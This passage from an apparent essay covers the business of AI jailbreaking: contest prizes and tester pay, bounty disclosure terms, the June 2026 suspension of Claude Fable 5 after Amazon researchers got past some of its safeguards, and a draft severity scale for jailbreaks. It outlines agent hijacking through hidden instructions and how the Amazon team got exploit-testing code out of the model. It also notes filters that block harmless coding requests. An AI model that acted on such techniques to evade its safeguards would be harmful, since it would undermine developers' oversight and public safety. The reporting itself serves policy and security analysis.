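The prizes were worth $37,500, of which $16,500 was cash, divided into six awards. The winning team received $5,000 in cash and $7,000 in credits from sponsors. The next four teams won between $500 and $4,000 each, and the best attack on one particular model won $2,000. Teams could have up to four members, so at most 24 people shared the cash, fewer than 1% of contestants.

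One of the winners, Valen Tagliabue, had a background in psychology. HackAPrompt puts his winnings at more than $28,000 and describes him as a full-time tester. According to Learn Prompting, Schulhoff's training company, he also won Anthropic's constitutional classifiers challenge, the contest that Pliny boycotted. Learn Prompting used his story to attract newcomers to the next HackAPrompt, telling them they needed no experience to compete or win. Such announcements leave out people who spent weeks on a contest and won nothing.

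Sources differ on how much that second edition, in 2025, was supposed to pay. Learn Prompting's *Inside HackAPrompt 1.0* (2024) promised $100,000, while a note that Schulhoff added to *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* promised $500,000. When Learn Prompting announced the contest with OpenAI, the total was $100,000, including $40,000 for the shortest jailbreaks, at $500 each, and $30,000 for the funniest and strangest. A contestant held one of the $500 prizes only until somebody else found a shorter prompt, so people could do a lot of work and still lose the money.

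HackAPrompt said on its home page that it had given away "over $100,000". That is about a fifth of the $500,000 promised, and it may include the 2023 prizes. The organisers may have paid more since, but there is no sign that contestants received close to the full amount.

As Pliny had required, the organisers published the entries to his track, which came to about 16,900 rows by July 2025. They also published a chart of how often contestants broke seven models, including two from OpenAI, which sponsored the contest. HackAPrompt's public collection contains only this dataset and the one from 2023. Entries to the other 2025 tracks seem to have stayed private, perhaps because nobody with Pliny's standing insisted on publishing them.

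Some jailbreakers compete without pay. In September 2024, LMSYS launched RedTeam Arena with Pliny and his BASI community (LMSYS, 2024). Thousands of people were already playing the game, in which they tried to get models to produce forbidden words and competed on a leaderboard. LMSYS stressed that it was "not a bug bounty program" and planned to publish the data after a short delay.

### From a contest to a client

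Gray Swan held its first contest in the same month. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants, who made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. The company used the contest to recruit from the start. *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, Dziemian's notice for the event, promised winners priority for jobs and internships at Gray Swan.

The company then turned the contest into a permanent website called the Arena. In an interview for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalled that contestants in the first contest broke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though a clever contestant could usually break them within about a day. A Melbourne lawyer did better than anyone else on the original Arena.

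A newcomer can begin with weekly practice challenges, which Gray Swan introduced in June 2025 with help from OwlSec, a community of red teamers. The company sets four new tasks every Wednesday. One might involve getting a chatbot to give a forbidden answer, while another might target an AI agent, a program that does tasks such as browsing the web for its user. The newcomer registers, picks a task and sends each message by hand, because the rules in Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* forbid automated scripts. The website scores each attempt immediately. Every success earns ten points and moves the newcomer up a public leaderboard.

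The points also count towards a profile that shows employers what kinds of attack a contestant has practised. But the website hides which company made each model, and contestants who try to find out risk disqualification. They must also keep their jailbreaks private until 30 days after the event, so employers can see a contestant's score before the jailbreaks that earned it can be published. On Bugtraq, hackers had attracted employers by publishing the flaws they found.

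A contestant with a good record can move on to larger contests, where AI companies put up the prizes. Gray Swan may then invite the best to join the testers it uses for its clients. Gray Swan (2025) reported in June 2025 that it had hired more than ten contractors, several full-time staff and some interns from the Arena. Fredrikson puts the Arena's community at about 15,000, counting members of its Discord channel, so even 30 hires would be only one in 500.

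Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. Contestants had to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would come across while working, such as a web page or a forum post. The new Arena also has beginners' challenges that stay open between contests, training certificates and a more formal route into client work. It is too early to know how other employers will view the certificates.

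Clients need more from a tester than a trick that worked once. A contestant at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, learned this in August 2024 and described the experience for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The convention's AI Village asked people to find faults missing from a model's published description. The contestant earned a first bounty with a jailbreak after the judges suggested improvements to the report. On the second day, the organisers added a higher tier for serious faults that contestants could demonstrate with hundreds of samples.

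The writer then showed that the model would readily summarise laws that did not exist, and submitted eight prompts as evidence, but the judges asked for 20. The finished report won the grand prize for the best single submission and led to a new warning in the model's description that it might give professional advice by accident.

Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village, later called red teaming "B.S.", according to Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025). The design of his group's contest suggests one reason why. A single jailbreak shows that a model can fail but not how often, and a company deciding whether to release a product needs to know both.

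### Private arenas

Gray Swan also runs private arenas for leading AI companies, with vetted participants who sign NDAs. Fredrikson told Kahn that everything on the public website has safeguards, but that a private arena sometimes offers a model without them. An AI company might want this to learn what its model could do in the worst case, but it would not give such a model to 15,000 strangers. Both kinds of arena run tests in simulated environments, and Gray Swan watches for signs that an agent is breaking out.

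There is good reason for the vetting, and probably for some of the secrecy, but the secrecy changes what testers get out of the work. Four winners of the first HackAPrompt could put their names on a paper, while someone who breaks an unreleased model in a private arena may not be able to tell a future employer about it. Pliny's group BT6 has accepted similar secrecy terms in some of its contracts.

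Gray Swan has a commercial reason to keep attacks secret, even those from its public contests. Its *Test Safety at Scale* offers AI developers tests against attacks that "haven't been published yet". Its *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* offers other businesses what the company learns from contestants, as "threat intelligence". Both products would be worth less if contestants immediately posted their jailbreaks on X. Miller had described the same problem in 2007, when a flaw lost its market value as soon as somebody published it.

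Some results become public. The US government's centre for AI standards, CAISI, worked with Gray Swan on a large contest and discussed the results in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan co-founder Andy Zou (2025) reported that contestants in the Arena had succeeded against all 50 agents they attacked, which came from ten leading AI laboratories, and had caused 60,000 violations of the agents' rules. Like FAR.AI's published costs, these totals don't give anyone a working attack, and they are good advertising for Gray Swan, which sells protection.

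### Harder targets and fewer testers

Fredrikson thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. In 2024 a contestant only had to talk a chatbot into an unauthorised answer. Many AI products are now agents, and an attacker may have to plant hidden text on a website or post images to a forum to reach one. Setting up the test and the attack takes much more technical skill. AI companies have also made their models considerably harder to break.

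The results for the strongest models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* support the last point. It did not hold for agents, at least until late 2025. Zou's figures include an average of one violation per 25 chats, so contestants who managed to set up an attack on an agent still succeeded fairly often.

Fredrikson's other remarks make the shortage look less severe. The number of people on Discord has not fallen, though he says it would have without a lot of work by his staff. He also thinks an undergraduate, even one from a non-technical subject, could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. His company sells access to skilled testers, so he has a commercial interest in clients thinking such people are scarce. Probably many people can still learn to jailbreak a model, but only a few keep at it long enough to become good at attacking agents.

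AI may take over part of the jailbreakers' work. In July 2026 OpenAI presented a model trained to attack its other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that existing red-teaming methods could not grow fast enough and had become a bottleneck. Gray Swan also sells automated testing. People still seem to add something, since FAR.AI's expert did much better than its low-effort attacker.

### What testers earn

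The $300,000 for the relaunched Arena would come to $20 each if split evenly among the 15,000 people on its Discord channel. None of them could collect it immediately, because under the payout policy in Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, the company pays contestants only once their total winnings exceed $100 and carries smaller sums forward to later contests.

The true average is probably higher, because most members of a Discord channel do not enter any given contest. Even so, contests that counted their entrants also paid little on average. In one of these, run by Microsoft, teams attacked a simulated email assistant. *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reported 621 participants in 224 teams.

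| Contest | Prize money | Entrants | Average per entrant | Attempts | Prize money per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 (cash only) | $16,500 | 2,800 | $6 | 600,000 | 3 cents |
| Gray Swan, 2024 | $40,000 | 631 | $63 | 100,000 | 40 cents |
| Microsoft, 2025 | $10,000 | 621 | $16 | 370,724 | 3 cents |

Hardly anyone wins the average amount, since most entrants win nothing and a few do quite well. By June 2025, Gray Swan had paid out more than $370,000 across its contests. Its largest prize fund up to then was $171,800, according to its list of past challenges.

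Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers* reports that Kameron Bettridge, a regular contestant, made $10,000 in almost a year from more than 1,000 challenges, or less than $10 for each. Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, started jailbreaking models for fun, partly because he was never a great supporter of AI and liked to see it fail.

Contract work pays by the hour. Mercor, which finds specialists for AI laboratories, advertised $70 to $84 an hour in *AI Safety Red Teamer* and $50 to $111 in *AI Red Team Specialist*. In August 2026 it offered $48 to $62 for AI safety work in English and Swedish, in an advertisement that a Canadian job site listed as *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026). To earn even $48 an hour, Bettridge would have had to finish each challenge in about 12 minutes. He already had a well-paid job, so the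 rate may not have mattered to him. It would matter more to someone who hoped to live on prizes, though contract work doesn't guarantee many hours either.

Contests are cheap for sponsors. At $70 an hour, $300,000 would buy about 4,300 hours of contract work, roughly two people for a year. For the same money, a contest attracts hundreds or thousands of people, and sponsors pay only for results. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of contests, because contestants spend much of their effort practicing. Only about 8% of the prompts that people tried in HackAPrompt's test area worked. But testers also learn the job by practicing, and in a contest they do most of it in their own time and at their own expense.

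### Who founded the testing companies, and who bought them

Researchers and engineers founded most of the companies that sell this testing. Gray Swan's founders were computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the company's *Latest News*. In HumanX's *Gray Swan*, a profile for a technology conference, the company says of attacks on language models, "We didn’t read about these attacks—we wrote the papers."

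Irregular tests how people might use AI models for cyberattacks or fraud, and has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, loved Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a schoolboy, The Information reports. He later worked on an IBM computer system built to debate people. Leonard Tang started Haize Labs in New York with friends from Harvard soon after they graduated. Machine-learning engineers founded Lakera, the Zurich company behind the jailbreaking game Gandalf, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

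The founders of L0pht and Comsec sold their own hacking skills. Jailbreakers have mostly joined the AI testing companies as contestants, contractors or employees, so somebody else usually decides which clients to take and what to publish. Pliny's group BT6 is an exception. Jailbreaking communities have also had some influence on the companies. OwlSec, for example, helped Gray Swan design its first weekly challenges.

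The founders and their investors also stand to gain most if the business succeeds. Gray Swan raised $40 million in a round led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona, more than 100 times what it had paid in prizes by June 2025. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the investors were also paying for software that monitors and protects AI systems. But the company presents its network of contestants as one of its main advantages over competitors, and prizewinners get no share in the company.

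Larger security firms have started to buy companies of this kind, as Symantec bought @stake in 2004. In 2024, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which a Harvard computer science professor had co-founded. In September 2025, the Israeli security company Check Point announced that it was buying Lakera, which had used the attacks people typed into Gandalf to build its filters. The players, including Pliny, had played for free, and presumably none of them got anything from the sale.

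CrowdStrike, which had bought HackAPrompt's sponsor Pangea, ran its own $100,000 contest from 31 August to 29 September 2026. Established security firms shunned Comsec in 1991 but now pay for people with similar skills. So far, they have more often bought companies that employ or train jailbreakers than companies that jailbreakers own.

### Complaints about pay and distress

Public complaints about pay from red teamers are hard to find. The nearest equivalent comes from American data workers, who label and rate material for AI companies. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union Communications Workers of America, they complain of low wages, unpaid training and waiting for work. Most of them are not red teamers, but the two jobs overlap. In one advertisement, Mercor asks red teamers to label a model's failures and produce data from them.

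Testers have said more about distress. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red teaming carries a distinct risk because testers help create the disturbing material, whereas content moderators review what other people made. A tester has to think like a violent or racist user, talk a model into producing what that user would want, record how harmful the output is, and then start again.

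Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done this work, wrote in the Boston Globe in January 2024 that it takes "a deep emotional toll". In interviews with other researchers, testers described guilt, nightmares, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. These accounts don't establish how many testers are affected.

Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment to help explain why people may feel guilty about what they say to a machine. Participants who gave electric shocks to a figure they knew was not real still showed physical signs of stress, though less so when they communicated with it only by text. Most chatbot testing resembles the text version, and an experiment like this cannot show lasting harm, so the testers' own accounts are better evidence.

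AI companies do not deny the problem. In describing how it works with outside testers, OpenAI recommends mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent. This seems to be the closest a company has come to responding on pay, though it gives no figure. Anthropic measured the well-being of participants in an early red-teaming project and found that they felt positive about the work. Pendse and colleagues accept that result but note that testers elsewhere had worse experiences. At DEF CON in 2024, four of Meta's own red teamers asked an audience to "be kind to your red teams!"

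Organisers can prevent some of the distress by choosing harmless targets. HackAPrompt's contestants in 2023 only had to make a model produce a silly phrase, and one of Gray Swan's tasks was to extract the lyrics of "Hotel California". But an AI company that wants to know whether its model will produce racist abuse or describe a murder needs somebody to ask the model to do so.

Secrecy probably makes such work harder to bear. Many content moderators also sign NDAs. With little recognition and no freedom to talk about their work, some came to feel that being able to do it meant something was wrong with them. Researchers found similar feelings among red teamers. Many testers are contractors without health benefits, so they may also struggle to pay for treatment. People in public contests can at least talk to each other on Discord, but they have no employer who might offer counselling.

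## What paid testers may publish, and the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

The secrecy terms of Gray Swan's private arenas and BT6's contracts aren't public, but some organisations publish at least part of what they ask of outside testers. In most of these programmes, the organisation that pays for a jailbreak also decides when the public hears about it.

### Terms for outside testers

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network of experts to test its models (OpenAI, 2023). In April 2026 it opened a bounty for biological jailbreaks, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), and in July it made the programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has also paid for jailbreaks (Anthropic, 2025). It runs a separate bounty for ordinary security flaws and last updated the rules for that bounty in May 2026. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, runs 0DIN, which buys flaws in other companies'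 AI models much as the Zero Day Initiative buys flaws in other companies' software.

| Programme | Who may take part | Payment | NDA | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Red Teaming Network, 2023 | Experts chosen by OpenAI | For time spent, at no stated rate | Yes | Possibly never |
| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | Applicants accepted by OpenAI | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Yes | No date given |
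| Anthropic jailbreak bounty, 2025 | Applicants invited by Anthropic | Up to $25,000 | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| Anthropic security bounty, May 2026 | Anyone not under sanctions | Yes, but nothing for jailbreaks | Not mentioned | After Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Mozilla's 0DIN, October 2026 | Adults with no business ties to Mozilla or the model's maker | $500 to $15,000 | Confidentiality under contract | When 0DIN publishes |

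OpenAI sought people for its network who knew a field such as chemistry, law or child safety, and did not require experience with AI. Members might work as little as five hours a year. They could still publish their own research, but they tested for OpenAI under an NDA, and some of that work could stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI pointed out that it had often published red teamers' findings itself. That is useful to the public, but OpenAI chooses which findings to publish and how to describe them.

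The biology bounty is stricter. In April, contestants had to find one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five dangerous questions in a new chat without setting off its moderation. The NDA covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications. Read literally, it stopped a winner from telling anyone even that the safeguards had failed. In July OpenAI raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and kept the NDA. There is a good case for hiding the prompt, since few jailbreaks could do more harm. The case for hiding the fact that somebody succeeded is weaker, because customers and regulators would learn a good deal from it and attackers would gain little.

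In March, OpenAI (2026) also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty. It pays, for example, for attacks that hijack an AI agent at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, as they were in the company's first bounty, which Albert complained about in 2023. OpenAI refers people interested in jailbreaks to its private campaigns. Anyone who wants OpenAI to pay for a jailbreak therefore generally has to apply first, and the biology programme also requires an NDA.

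Anthropic's jailbreak bounties have developed similarly. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safety system, and in 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000. Participants got access to unreleased filters, so Anthropic probably wanted some confidentiality, but its 2025 announcement contains no rule on publication. In May 2025 the company also began letting people report universal biological-threat jailbreaks they had seen on social media and forums, so it can learn from hobbyists' posts without hiring the hobbyists.

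Anthropic's rule for ordinary security flaws is clearer. The company says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to tell anyone that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. It sets no deadline for providing that confirmation. The blogger binreaper complained about roughly this arrangement.

Of the five programmes, only 0DIN pays for jailbreaks without selecting testers first. Its top reward is $15,000, but a jailbreak usually earns $5,000 at most. Finders can stay anonymous in public but must show 0DIN government identification to be paid, which would be awkward for someone as private as Pliny. People who work for an AI company, even as contractors, can't sell 0DIN a flaw in that company's products.

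Finders must keep a flaw secret for two weeks while 0DIN checks their report. If they accept a contract, they must keep it secret until 0DIN publishes it. For flaws in applications, 0DIN gives vendors that respond up to 120 days. It sets no deadline for flaws in models, and publishes them once it decides, "in our sole discretion", that they no longer matter much for mainstream models. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 published reports and 767 hidden ones. Vendors can ask for the full details, and 0DIN's paying customers get access hundreds of days before the public. Like Gray Swan, 0DIN earns money from jailbreaks while they are secret, so it has a commercial reason not to publish them quickly.

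### Testing without an invitation

Someone who tests a model outside these programmes may be breaking the company's rules. In March 2024 a large group of researchers published an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour" to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. They wanted independent testers to be able to work without the company's permission.

A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a paper with 34 authors, said that independent testers still lacked this protection. As a result, it said, many researchers did not report flaws at all or told only one of the affected companies. Its proposals included legal wording for companies to adopt and a central body to pass each report to every affected developer.

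Anthropic has granted part of what the letter asked for. It promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the rules of its security bounty. But the bounty excludes jailbreaks, and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025 also excludes "adversarial testing of our models", though the company welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email. It is doubtful whether the promise protects someone who jailbreaks Claude at home, and the promise does not stop Anthropic from closing that person's account.

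Even well-connected testers have little say in what happens to their reports. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that estimated the cost of breaking each model, tests unreleased models for many developers. Its head, Gleave, co-wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which describes companies that listen but dispute how serious a jailbreak is, decide on their own when to fix it and do not guarantee that they will act. The article names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

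Some professional testers have responded by setting their own terms. Transluce wrote its disclosure policy to meet an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires independent evaluators to publish such a policy and follow it. A client therefore knows before signing a contract that the tester expects to publish.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its scheme for using AI to defend computer systems.

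Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what followed, largely from unnamed sources. On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials and shared its researchers' report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon said only that governments often sought its advice on security risks and that it did not discuss the details.

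Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further explanation. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls.

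The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been available for three days.

Officials made their case mostly through the press and on X. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the jailbreak as an isolated problem. The source said the government would not have stepped in if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. An official said other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not exceed the level of Mythos. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable 5 would return to general release, according to Windows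 Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had not released anything dangerous. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

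The company also explained why Fable 5 had refused. It had set the model's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak would have to get through this "safety margin" before reaching anything harmful. In its view, Amazon's technique had only unlocked requests within that margin.

If Anthropic ran these comparisons fairly, they are strong evidence that this particular jailbreak gave attackers very little, but they don't fully answer the government's worry. Fable 5's safeguards were the only thing keeping the public from a model that officials considered uniquely dangerous, so officials had some reason to treat any gap as a warning. Even so, such a warning seems a weak basis for suspending a product worldwide the next day, especially since a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

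### Katie Moussouris reads the report

Anthropic privately sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty advocate and former @stake employee who now runs Luta Security. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

By Moussouris's account, the researchers gave Anthropic's models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped with repairs. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris did not consider this a way past the safeguards. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thought helping them was the most valuable thing an AI model could do for security.

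Her description sounds milder than Anthropic's, which includes a demonstration of an exploit. The two may be describing the same code, because a script that checks whether a repair works can also show how to attack a machine without the repair. Experts can therefore disagree about whether the same result is a weapon. Moussouris joked about a T-shirt with the researchers' request on the front and "this shirt is a munition" on the back, like the clothes printed with encryption code that opponents of encryption export controls wore in the 1990s.

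Moussouris had also dealt with export rules that unintentionally restricted disclosure. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and related technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it covered people reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

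Anthropic chose her as its reader, and her company sells help with handling security flaws, so she was not neutral. But Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she says Anthropic was not paying her. She also sat on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose secretary had issued the order she called "misguided". Like Schneier in 2003, she ran her own firm and did not need an employer's permission to criticise anyone.

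Moussouris was only half right when she wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic trained a new filter in less than three weeks and says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but admits that the filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" and repeated an old argument for full disclosure, that security through obscurity was not the answer.

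On 15 June, about 100 security professionals called on the government in a letter to lift the controls. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, lists Moussouris and Chris Wysopal, formerly Weld Pond of L0pht, among them. They argued that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so their letter adds little to her own assessment of the jailbreak, though it is good evidence of how much defenders valued the model.

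Secrecy caused much of this difficulty. Amazon's report went to the government and the vendor, and for several days only one outsider, chosen by the vendor, could tell the public what was in it. Publishing a version without the working details would have let other experts check whether weaker models could do the same thing.

### What changed after 30 June

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" fits the "de-facto licensing regime" that one person described to Axios when the controls began.

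Anthropic promised to notify the US government when it identified significant jailbreaks, and to share its reports on misuse with officials before publishing them. Anyone who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic may therefore be indirectly reporting it to the government too. In coordinated disclosure, a vendor usually risks no more than embarrassment and the cost of a fix. After June, Anthropic also had to consider that a report could lead to another suspension like the 18-day one, which would cut off its users too. Pliny said he withheld his technique in July partly because he feared more bans.

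The company also opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, where security researchers can submit possible jailbreaks that would help with cyberattacks. It covers Fable 5 and fills a gap left by the invitation-only biology bounties and the security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic said a new team would watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It did not announce a reward, an NDA or a publication rule at launch, so the programme is hard to compare with the others.

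Many of the people best able to contribute can't readily use Fable 5 for their own work. Its filters are meant to block penetration testing and bug bounty hunting, because Anthropic can't yet tell a hired tester from a criminal asking for the same help.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute in June was partly about how bad the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale it had worked on with Glasswing partners. It named Amazon as one of its partners in the effort. The scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

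A jailbreak gets points for four things. Capability gain is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort attackers need to use the technique once they know it. Discoverability is how easily they can obtain the technique. The points are added together, except that a jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. The total sets a minimum rating. Assessors can raise the rating if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

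Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

By that reasoning, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably rate CJS-0 too, since Anthropic found that other models could do everything in Amazon's report. This is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale while recovering from the suspension, but it doesn't make the rule wrong. Still, officials who think a model is dangerous in itself may not accept a comparison with weaker models as settling the question.

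### Whether the scale rewards silence

The rule on discoverability is directly relevant to publication. It gives the highest score to a technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be, and zero to one that takes months of specialist work or that "a trusted reporter" keeps confidential.

Suppose that Ruth, the translator in the earlier example, finds a universal jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks. If she tells the company in confidence and it trusts her, her report adds nothing to the jailbreak's discoverability score. Posting the prompt on X would raise the score, by four points assuming that discoverability is scored out of four, as capability gain is.

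There is a sensible case for this, because severity is meant to measure danger, and a jailbreak that any criminal can copy is more dangerous than one known only to Ruth and the company's engineers. A company with ten reports should deal with the public one first, other things being equal. Keeping a serious jailbreak secret also can't make it look harmless, because the other three scores still count and assessors can raise the total. A shared scale might also help finders like FAR.AI, who now have to argue about severity with the company that decides it.

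The scale also doesn't clearly reward the finder for keeping quiet. Anthropic proposes to use it to decide how urgently to respond. If Ruth stays silent, her report may get a lower score and she may wait longer for a fix, so an impatient finder has a reason to publish. If the company ever based payments on the scale, she would also earn less by staying silent, unless the contract corrected for it.

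The company has more to gain from silence, because it can keep its scores down by persuading finders to say nothing, and since June a high score might bring a call from the government. It could also say, correctly under its own rules, that anyone who published a jailbreak had made it more severe. That would be a new criticism of full disclosure, and it would apply even if the company had ignored the finder's private report for months. The draft does not define a trusted reporter. If companies decide who counts, they may prefer people under contract to people like Pliny. Anthropic had publicly disputed Pliny's claim to have broken Fable 5.

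The rule also assumes that confidential techniques stay confidential, but the private prompts on Discord didn't. The draft gives easy techniques full marks whether or not anyone has published them, but it doesn't account for a difficult technique that a hostile intelligence service has found independently, because nobody at the company would know of the discovery.

Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed its own system for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. Resilient Cyber had already asked, in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, what Anthropic could borrow from CVSS for its own draft. CVSS gives a flaw a base score for what it lets an attacker do, and adjusts separately for whether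 working attack code is in circulation. Jailbreak scales could usefully do the same. Ruth's post would then change how urgently the company had to act, but the company could not use her silence to make the jailbreak look less serious.
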